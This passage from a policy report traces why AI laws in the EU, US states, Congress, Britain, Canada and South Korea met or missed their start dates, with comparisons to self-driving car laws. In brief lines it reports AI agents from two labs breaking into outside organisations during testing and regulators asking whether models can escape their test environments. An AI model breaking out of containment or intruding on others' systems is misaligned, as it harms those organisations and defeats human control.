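| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Telling users about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | None |
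| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI child abuse material | Not in the text | 2 December 2026 | New |

The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, almost exactly two years after the Act did. Over those 24 months, the date for stand-alone high-risk systems slipped by 16 months, a slip rate of 0.67, and the date for those in products slipped by 12 months, a rate of 0.5. In July 2026 the remaining waits were about 1.35 years and 2 years. Dividing each wait by 1 minus its slip rate gives roughly four years, which puts both projected dates at August 2030.

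That is a poor forecast, because each date has moved only once. Legislators may have chosen the new dates more carefully than the old ones. The calculation also depends on the causes of the first delay continuing, so it matters what they were.

### Why the high-risk duties slipped

A high-risk system is one that legislators thought could seriously harm people's safety or rights. Some are stand-alone tools, such as software that screens job applicants, and others are safety parts of products that already need independent testing. The maker has to control the quality of its data, keep records, provide for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and secure. Before selling the system, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements.

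The Act states the requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical documents from Europe's standards bodies. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. Without one, the company has to decide what level of accuracy is enough, and the regulator may disagree. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed that deadline.

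National governments were late too. They had to appoint authorities to supervise most high-risk systems and to approve the outside assessors that some systems need. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to tell the Commission who their single point of contact would be. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

People could see the problem well before the Commission acted on it. In early June 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told ministers she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were late. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause later that month. In early July more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and the French AI company Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. On 4 July Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said there would be no pause and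 no grace period.

On 19 November 2025, four and a half months after Regnier's denial, the Commission proposed the delay. Regnier was right about the duties due that August, and a spokesman can only describe current policy. But Virkkunen's statement was the better guide because she named the condition that would decide whether there was a delay, and anyone could check whether the standards were on schedule.

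Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have started six or 12 months after the Commission decided that companies had enough support, as Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains. The latest possible start dates were 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so Romano's *EU Commission proposes postponement and simplification for high-risk artificial intelligence standards* reported a delay of 16 months "at most". Legislators removed the requirement for a Commission decision and made the latest dates the actual start dates. Companies can plan more easily around fixed dates, but the duties can no longer start early if the standards are ready ahead of time.

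The amendment took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 months for the Act. Even so, it entered into force only six days before the high-risk duties would have applied. EU laws normally enter into force on the twentieth day after publication. That would have been 13 August, 11 days after the duties were due to apply, so legislators brought the amendment into force on the third day after publication.

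In the recitals (the explanatory opening paragraphs) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators attributed the delay to late standards and late national authorities. Gleiss Lutz's *Commission's digital omnibus proposal to simplify the Artificial Intelligence Act* puts more weight on sustained criticism of the Act's scope and technical demands. Both explanations are probably right. The missing standards made the original date hard to defend, but legislators also loosened duties unrelated to standards.

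One of these was the duty to train staff, which took effect on schedule in February 2025. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to support its development, and the law states that they need not guarantee any particular level. A forecast of the application date would have been correct, but the duty lasted less than 18 months in its original form.

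### The dates that held

The first prohibitions, which cover practices such as unfair social scoring and harmful manipulation, began to apply on 2 February 2025, as the Act required. Companies did not need a technical standard to know they had to stop these practices.

The duties on general-purpose models are a harder test, because companies did need guidance. According to *Recital 179* of the Act, the Commission was supposed to have a code of practice ready by 2 May 2025 so that companies could show that they complied. It published the code on 10 July, ten weeks late. The duties still started on 2 August, so late guidance did not always delay a duty. The Commission's announcement, copied in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, also pointed companies to new guidelines and a template for describing their training data.

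Companies that had put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet these duties, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The high-risk rules contain a similar exception. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the application date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Both exceptions delay when the rules reach products people already use.

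The ban on nudification apps, which generate realistic sexual images of real people without their consent, shows how quickly the EU can act. The Omnibus banned these apps and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and both bans applied from 2 December 2026, 128 days after the Omnibus entered into force. The nudification ban covers apps built for the purpose, as well as other systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Companies have to judge what counts as reasonable without a harmonised standard. Legislators accepted that uncertainty here, although they had cited it as a reason for delaying the high-risk duties.

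### Application without enforcement

The duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Its powers to investigate, order changes and impose fines began on 2 August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can now demand documents, test models, restrict them or have them withdrawn. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began.

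The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with the most advanced models received extra questions.

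According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), the requests mostly went to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into outside organisations during the summer, were already in contact with it and had voluntarily handed over documents. In October the AI Office reportedly judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this step as the first test of the rules.

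The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports lawyers' view that this exemption puts testing out of the AI Office's reach. The Commission is still asking whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. If the lawyers are right, the EU's enforceable rule on frontier AI does not apply to the kind of accident that prompted the rule's first serious use.

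On 11 September Regnier, who had denied the pause in 2025, said the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. At the time, the first high-risk duties were almost 15 months away. His statement reasonably described the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, but a company selling recruitment software would have been wrong to rely on it.

The furthest step reported by the start of December was a formal request for information. If such a request counts as enforcement, enforcement began in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal and about a year after the duties applied. No fine had been reported. Companies could be fined for incomplete or misleading answers as well as for breaking the main rules, which gives the AI Office a quicker route to a first fine. Before it orders a company to change or withdraw a model, it normally holds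 a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments.

Enforcement of the nudification ban will also depend on national authorities, which supervise most AI systems that do not come from the maker of the underlying model. The European Commission said in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that effective enforcement would depend on governments designating these authorities properly and giving them enough resources. In countries that have not done so, the ban may apply without anyone ready to enforce it.

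### Length, standards and opposition

The postponed high-risk sections of the AI Act run to 22 articles, while the first prohibitions take up one and the duties on general-purpose models take up six. Length seems to matter mainly because a longer text leaves more for other people to finish. Within the single article on transparency, the duties to tell people about chatbots and deepfakes started on time, but the duty to put machine-readable marks on AI content, which needs a technical solution, got four extra months for systems already on the market.

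Opposition is a weaker explanation. The chief executives asked for their pause a month before the duties on general-purpose models were due, and those duties started anyway. The nudification ban had little organised opposition and applied quickly, but the duties that companies had fought also applied quickly. Opposition probably affected how the EU responded once the standards were late. Postponement was not the only option, since the Act allowed the Commission to write "common specifications" as a substitute.

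Reliance on standards best explains which dates moved, but the rules for general-purpose models show that this explanation needs some refinement. Their code of practice was also late, yet their date held. The AI Office organised the drafting itself and did not need 27 governments to appoint anyone. Companies also knew that the Office could not fine them for another year, which made the date easier to keep. The high-risk duties depended on standards bodies, national authorities and outside assessors, and a delay by any of them could hold up the rest. British ministers made a similar distinction when they started the permit part of their 2024 Act early and left the parts that needed more drafting until later.

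This pattern does not prove what causes delays, because there are few dates to compare and several causes tend to occur together. It does suggest that the Commission's publication deadlines are worth watching before December 2027. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines for high-risk systems in products, and until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring systems after sale, only three months before the first high-risk duties apply. Legislators asked the Commission to have the supporting documents ready "in due time", but in 2024 they also assumed that such documents would be ready in time.

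A second postponement would need another law. The Omnibus took eight months even though legislators were in a hurry, so the Commission would probably have to propose a further delay by about April 2027. If the standards are still unfinished by then and no proposal has appeared, the duties will most likely apply on time, with regulators enforcing them gently at first.

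## AI laws outside the European Union

The European Union's AI law was in force before its dates began to change. Outside the EU, most forecasts failed earlier, because legislatures did not pass the bills that politicians had promised. As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, and neither Britain nor Canada has a general AI law. South Korea and several American states do have AI laws, some of which took effect on the date set in their text.

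### Months, not years

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, launched a plan for regulating AI and said legislation would take months rather than years. That autumn he invited company heads, researchers and unions to nine private forums. These led to a roadmap, published by four senators in May 2024, that left the committees to write the bills. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a general AI law, and the next Congress has not passed one either. If "months" meant a year at most, the legislation is two and a half years late so far.

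In September 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, published an outline for an AI law that would require companies to get a licence for the most advanced models. Blumenthal told a hearing that regulation was certain and only its timing and content were undecided. Three years later, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

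President Joe Biden moved faster because he did not need Congress. His executive order of 30 October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The department began requiring these reports on time, under a 1950 law on defence production. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A forecaster who expected an order instead of a statute would have been right about how regulation would begin, but the reporting duty lasted only about a year.

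### California's second attempt

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and, from January 2026, hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size rather than by the risk of their uses.

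Newsom also said he would work on the subject with the legislature in its next session, and exactly a year later he signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report with each new model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

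SB 53 was easier to put into effect than SB 1047 would have been. The largest AI companies already published their own safety frameworks, and the emergency office mainly needed a way to receive reports. Nobody had to choose an ambitious start date, since 1 January is the default for most Californian laws. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that the choices California makes while implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Officials were evidently still making some of those choices more than ten months after the duties began.

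New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier models, in June 2025. The bill's duties were to start 90 days after the governor signed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December, but only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought the law closer to SB 53, cut the maximum fines and moved the start to 1 January 2027. Without the amendments, the duties would have started in March 2026. A forecaster who had read the bill carefully in the summer of 2025 would have been wrong by more than nine months, because the final negotiation took place after the vote.

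Illinois enacted a third frontier law, SB 315, in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states chose transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The states' choice also helps explain when the laws passed, because a state can require a company to publish its plans without first deciding what a good plan contains.

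Massachusetts may go further by requiring outside evaluators to check the most advanced models for catastrophic dangers. Its Senate voted for this in July 2026, but the provision is part of an economic development bill, and the House version does not include it. Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July. Unfinished bills die when the session ends on 5 January 2027, according to Mendelsohn (2026), *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. One senior negotiator is optimistic, while another has warned that legislators might not finish all 12 of the bills in negotiation. AV START's supporters had also hoped to pass their bill as part of a larger one.

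### The Colorado law that never started

Colorado's AI Act was much broader than California's. It covered any AI system, not just frontier models, that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, health care and similar matters, so it reached employers and landlords as well as AI companies. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, and most of its duties were due to apply from 1 February 2026.

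When Polis signed the 2024 Colorado act, he expressed "reservations" (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026) and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that August they delayed the act until 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before that date, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The 2024 act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

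Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, attributes the retreat to criticism of the act's broad scope, its burden on businesses and uncertainty about how to comply. The act also faced a federal legal challenge, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The new law drops the impact assessments and risk-management programmes but keeps duties to inform and document, and rights for the people affected. It also requires the state to write detailed rules, which the 2024 act only allowed, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

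The start date of Colorado's AI law moved back 11 months over the 24 months from May 2024 to May 2026, a slip rate of 0.46. Dividing the remaining wait of about seven and a half months by 1 − 0.46 gives 14 months, which would put the start in July 2027. But this calculation treats two different laws as one event, and the legislative calendar is a better guide here. Colorado's legislature is not due to meet again until after the current start date of 1 January 2027, so a further delay would require a special session or court action. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes a pending challenge by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, that could lead to such a delay.

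### Attempts to override the states

Technology companies and many Republican leaders want one national rulebook instead of separate state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders then tried to use the annual defence bill to override state AI laws, but gave up in December.

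Trump responded that month with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that no president or agency can cancel one, and has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since that month.

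The next attempt was bipartisan. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would back preemption, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. He persuaded Lori Trahan, who has also questioned Waymo's stoppages, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. On 4 June 2026 they published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft, a text released for comment before formal introduction.

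The draft ran to 269 pages and covered subjects from school lessons to the cooling of data centres. Its frontier provisions resembled SB 53 but added a major requirement that developers with revenue above $500 million hire licensed outside organisations to check whether their safety frameworks were good enough and whether they followed them. In return, the draft would have overridden for three years any state law aimed specifically at the development of AI models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Laws on how people use AI would have remained in force.

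Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the text did not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the draft a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. His group had started advertising against the idea in Trahan's state before the draft appeared. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

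Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) predicted a "difficult path forward" for the draft and noted that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Democrats disliked the draft's effect on states, and the administration disliked its possible effect on companies, so a concession to either could lose the other's support. Axios's forecast has held up better than those of the politicians it was covering.

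Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It dropped the material on schools and workers and narrowed the preemption. The bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, but would have let them regulate other aspects of AI development. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees the same day. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

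Senate negotiators were drafting their own bill, which would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The majority leader by then was John Thune, whose driverless-car bill had died in 2018 partly over preemption. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) found no consensus in Congress in September and reported that Trump still opposed regulation.

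By the end of November the industry had lost the argument in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Congress was considering a federal minimum that states could exceed. It has not preempted state AI laws in the 18 months since the House first voted to do so.

### Three proposals in December 2026

The main US federal proposals on frontier AI are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

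Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, because it has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to assess companies. Obernolte has not signed up to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. The July version shows how quickly its sponsors thought such a system could start, as it would have given a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write rules on companies' safety frameworks, on licensing the assessors, and on which changes to a model or framework count as significant. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could also have suspended work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

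That timetable looks far too short. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the July text created the Under Secretary's position in one line of its definitions and made all the mandatory rules due within 180 days. The government would have to fill the post and hire staff before anyone could draft the rules. Britain's permit rules for driverless services took about ten months to go from consultation to taking effect, and the department responsible for them already existed.

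Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December, according to his announcement on Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say it would put the Trump administration's current approach into law. In June the administration had asked only for voluntary reviews, so federal practice has changed greatly in six months without a statute. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. That deadline will arrive long before any duty in the three proposals would take effect, although the next president could withdraw it as easily as Biden's order was withdrawn.

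The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. The outline promised civil penalties and "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew.

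Under the draft, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the draft on 3 January 2027, the first day of its new term, those measures would begin in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this a very long wait, given the pace of AI. Yet 18 months may be too short, since officials would have to write safety standards and recruit evaluators in that time, and Europe's standards bodies failed to finish their standards for high-risk systems in about two years. A shorter deadline would not speed up this work, but Congress could start the measures that need no standards sooner, as the draft does with the emergency powers.

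The sponsors will also have to start again soon, because bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January will lapse. Democrats will control the House after that, which should help proposals that leave state laws in place. Ted Lieu, a senior House Democrat, said in June that his party's AI commission would propose its own framework "by the end of the year", according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*. Anyone can check that forecast on 31 December.

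### Britain, Canada and South Korea

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Labour won that July, but the new government's first programme included no AI bill, only a statement that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a *Financial Times* conference that the law would come within the next year. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration, and in June that it would wait for the next session of Parliament. Britain has since changed its technology secretary and prime minister. The year Kyle gave ended in November 2025, and Britain still has no such law.

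Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The text left ministers to define the "high-impact" systems it would regulate. In March 2023 the government said it would need about two years after enactment to consult and write those rules, so the act would come into force no earlier than 2025. The government was more open than most political forecasters about the work needed after passage, but it assumed the bill would pass. The bill died in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament on 6 January 2025. The responsible minister in the next government said he would not bring AIDA back in its old form.

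South Korea's first AI bill also failed to pass. It cleared a subcommittee in February 2023 but lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The government wanted a law by the end of that year, and the new Assembly merged 19 bills and passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December. The act gave companies and officials one year to prepare after its publication in January 2025, and it took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026.

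The act requires human oversight of high-impact AI, labels on AI-generated content and safety measures for models trained with very large amounts of computing. Some legislators and industry groups asked to delay the regulatory duties by up to three years. The government kept the start date but promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, so companies had less reason to fight the start date than in Europe or Colorado.

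### How many dates held

The table gives the first firm date for each law or bill. It leaves out the federal proposals of December 2026 and Illinois's law, which is only months old.

| Law or bill | First date given | Enactment | Start | Did the date hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General US AI law | Schumer, 2023: within months | None | None | No |
| Canada's AIDA | Government, 2023: no earlier than 2025 | None; lapsed January 2025 | None | No |
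| California's SB 1047 | Bill text: January 2025 | None; veto in September 2024 | None | No |
| British frontier AI law | Kyle, 2024: within a year | None | None | No |
| Colorado's AI Act | Act: 1 February 2026 | May 2024 | Never | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Act: 22 January 2026 | January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Act: 1 January 2026 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Yes |
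| New York's RAISE Act | Legislature's text: 90 days after signature | December 2025 | Due 1 January 2027 | No |
| Colorado's replacement law | Act: 1 January 2027 | May 2026 | Due 1 January 2027 | Not yet due |

Two of the eight dates that have come due (25%) held. Canada's forecast was literally true, like Brooks's "no earlier than" dates, but anyone who planned for a law in 2025 would have been wrong.

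The 25% combines four dates in proposals that never passed, none of which could hold, with four in texts that became law, two of which did. Four of the seven dates in the AI Act's 2024 text also held, bringing the total for enacted laws to six out of 11. Enactment therefore made a date far more reliable, but still only slightly more likely to hold than not.

The sample is small, and the dates within one law are related. It also consists of prominent laws, which attract the kind of opposition that gets dates changed. Minor AI laws often start on time without much notice, so the share of dates met is probably higher across all AI legislation.

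### Narrow laws and broad ones

Narrow laws have generally taken effect sooner after signing. California's SB 53 took three months. Colorado's original, broader law was due to take effect after more than 20 months but never did, and its narrower replacement allows less than eight. New York's law is an exception, because it is as narrow as California's but will have taken about a year, as long as South Korea's broad act.

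Two other Californian laws from September 2024 help to separate the effects of scope and technical difficulty on delays, because both are narrow and both were due to start on 1 January 2026. AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, took effect on time. SB 942 requires large providers to put detectable marks on AI-made images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. Legislators delayed it to 2 August 2026. As with the EU's rules on AI content, the delayed duty was the one that needed working technology.

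The amount of unfinished work seems to predict delay better than a law's scope does. South Korea's ministry finished its detailed rules in time, and because the fines were light, the law could start before companies were fully ready. Colorado's original act required employers and other businesses to build compliance programmes from scratch, and many of them lobbied against it. By this measure, the rules that Colorado's replacement law requires are a reason for caution about its start date, even though the law is shorter.

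Broad proposals have also tended to return in narrower form. California went from SB 1047 to the narrower SB 53 in a year, Colorado took two years to narrow its rules, and Obernolte and Trahan cut their 269-page draft down to the FRONTIER Act in seven weeks. Britain's plans grew instead. The original promise covered only a handful of companies, but by June 2025 ministers were reportedly planning a comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright, and the bill's expected date moved back by most of a year.

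## Where frontier AI differs from self-driving cars

AI laws have missed their dates for many of the same reasons that self-driving laws did, and the politics are similar enough to forecast in the same way. But the technologies behave differently, and some of the errors people made about cars are reversed for AI.

### Why the lesson should carry over

Some of the same people in Washington are handling both self-driving cars and AI. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that John Thune, who co-wrote AV START, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on an AI bill that still looked a long way from a deal in October 2026. It also reports that Brett Guthrie, days after missing his September deadline for a driverless-car law, backed a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue".

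A dispute over state laws helped to stop AV START, and a similar one has arisen over AI. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that no existing preemption law uses this phrase, so it is unclear how a court would read it. He thinks most AI safety groups would drop their opposition if the text clearly replaced only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The sponsors narrowed the preemption in July but still presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Foley & Lardner made the same argument for a federal driverless-car law.

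Both kinds of law also depend on technical detail that legislators leave to others. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds growing agreement on the outline of frontier rules but continuing disagreement over definitions and scope, which have often held up legislation. Illinois passed an act without settling such details. It requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", gives no agency explicit power to define them, and lets AI companies pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. The federal draft would have let an agency license auditors and set minimum requirements, but someone would first have had to write those requirements. A law can therefore start on time because it settles little. California's SB 53 did start on time, and Elon Musk's xAI complies with it, in Bullock's account, by publishing a bare-bones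 safety framework.

European experts also expected the later stages to matter most. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 policymakers, academics and others in two rounds in 2024. The group agreed that whether AI rules stay useful will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on the rules' scope or technical details. Very few respondents came from industry, so the result is weak evidence of what companies expected.

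Many people can block a federal AI law. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that the new Congress may want strict rules, but a bill has to survive the veto of a president whose administration prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Politicians also have the same incentive to name early dates that carmakers had. Schumer and Kyle gained attention by promising AI laws soon and lost little when the dates passed without them.

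### Capabilities that arrived early

People who forecast self-driving cars usually expected the technology too soon, whereas AI experts have had to move their forecasts earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compares two large surveys of AI researchers. The median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

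The forecast date moved 13 years earlier in one year, a slip rate of −13. In 2023 the wait was 24 years, so the slip-rate correction gives 24 ÷ 14, or 1.7 years, which puts arrival in about 2025. That did not happen. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that models could not yet build their successors without human help, though they might in the near future. The formula gave absurdly late dates for Tesla and the British government, but a date that was too early here, so large revisions in either direction are a poor basis for predicting the next one.

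Question wording may explain part of the shift, since Sarma and colleagues report that wording the same event differently can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, as much as the whole change between the surveys. The survey respondents' date for the full automation of human work also moved, from 2164 to 2116. That is still 69 years after their date for machines that beat humans at every task. Full automation requires businesses to deploy the machines, so this gap resembles the much shorter one between a first driverless ride and a service at scale.

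Other methods agree on the direction. Metaculus forecasts of general AI went from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025, and by early 2026 prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central dates in the 2030s. Leading benchmarks of AI ability often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Sarma and colleagues suggested signs that would undermine the longer timelines, including AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. By November 2026 Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). The evaluator METR found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Neither measure is the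 same as the one Sarma and colleagues suggested, but both point to the shorter timelines.

Legislators face a different problem when AI capabilities arrive early. NHTSA moved its braking deadline because the technology had progressed more slowly than it expected. An AI rule is more likely to take effect on time, but after the models have changed. The EU had this problem during its negotiations, when it had to add duties for general-purpose models that its 2021 proposal had not mentioned. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act could cover several rounds of competition. Because of this speed, some people have turned to the companies. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter asking frontier laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement with one another that outsiders could verify,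 while still calling for state, federal and international action.

### Permission and restriction

Most self-driving laws gave companies something they wanted, such as the right to run a car with nobody inside or to sell more cars without a steering wheel, whereas most frontier AI laws impose duties. A company with a finished product has to wait if a permission is late, but it can keep selling if a restriction is late. California's late driverless rules probably did little harm, but a three-year delay to an AI rule would leave hundreds of millions of people using models the rule was meant to cover.

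This changes who benefits from waiting. A company that dislikes an AI bill only needs to keep it from a vote, and can sell its models in the meantime. Supporters of AV START had to get a bill passed to gain anything. The difference is smaller than this suggests, though, because driverless cars did not need much permission either. Smith was right that they were already legal in places like Arizona, and Waymo reached 15 cities without a federal statute.

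Preemption is the part of AI legislation that most resembles the old self-driving bills, because it would free companies from state rules. Until the summer of 2026, sponsors offered it in exchange for federal duties. None of the three main federal proposals of December 2026 would override stronger state laws, which removes one of the main objections that stopped AV START. But leaving out preemption also removes what many Republicans and companies hoped to get from a federal law, so the bills may be no easier to pass.

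Until 12 June 2026, an American company could release a model without asking the government for permission. That day, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock calls this a "de facto licensing regime" and objects that officials used powers never designed for AI and gave the company no due process. By December, Hashim and colleagues were describing the MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release as a formal version of what the administration already does.

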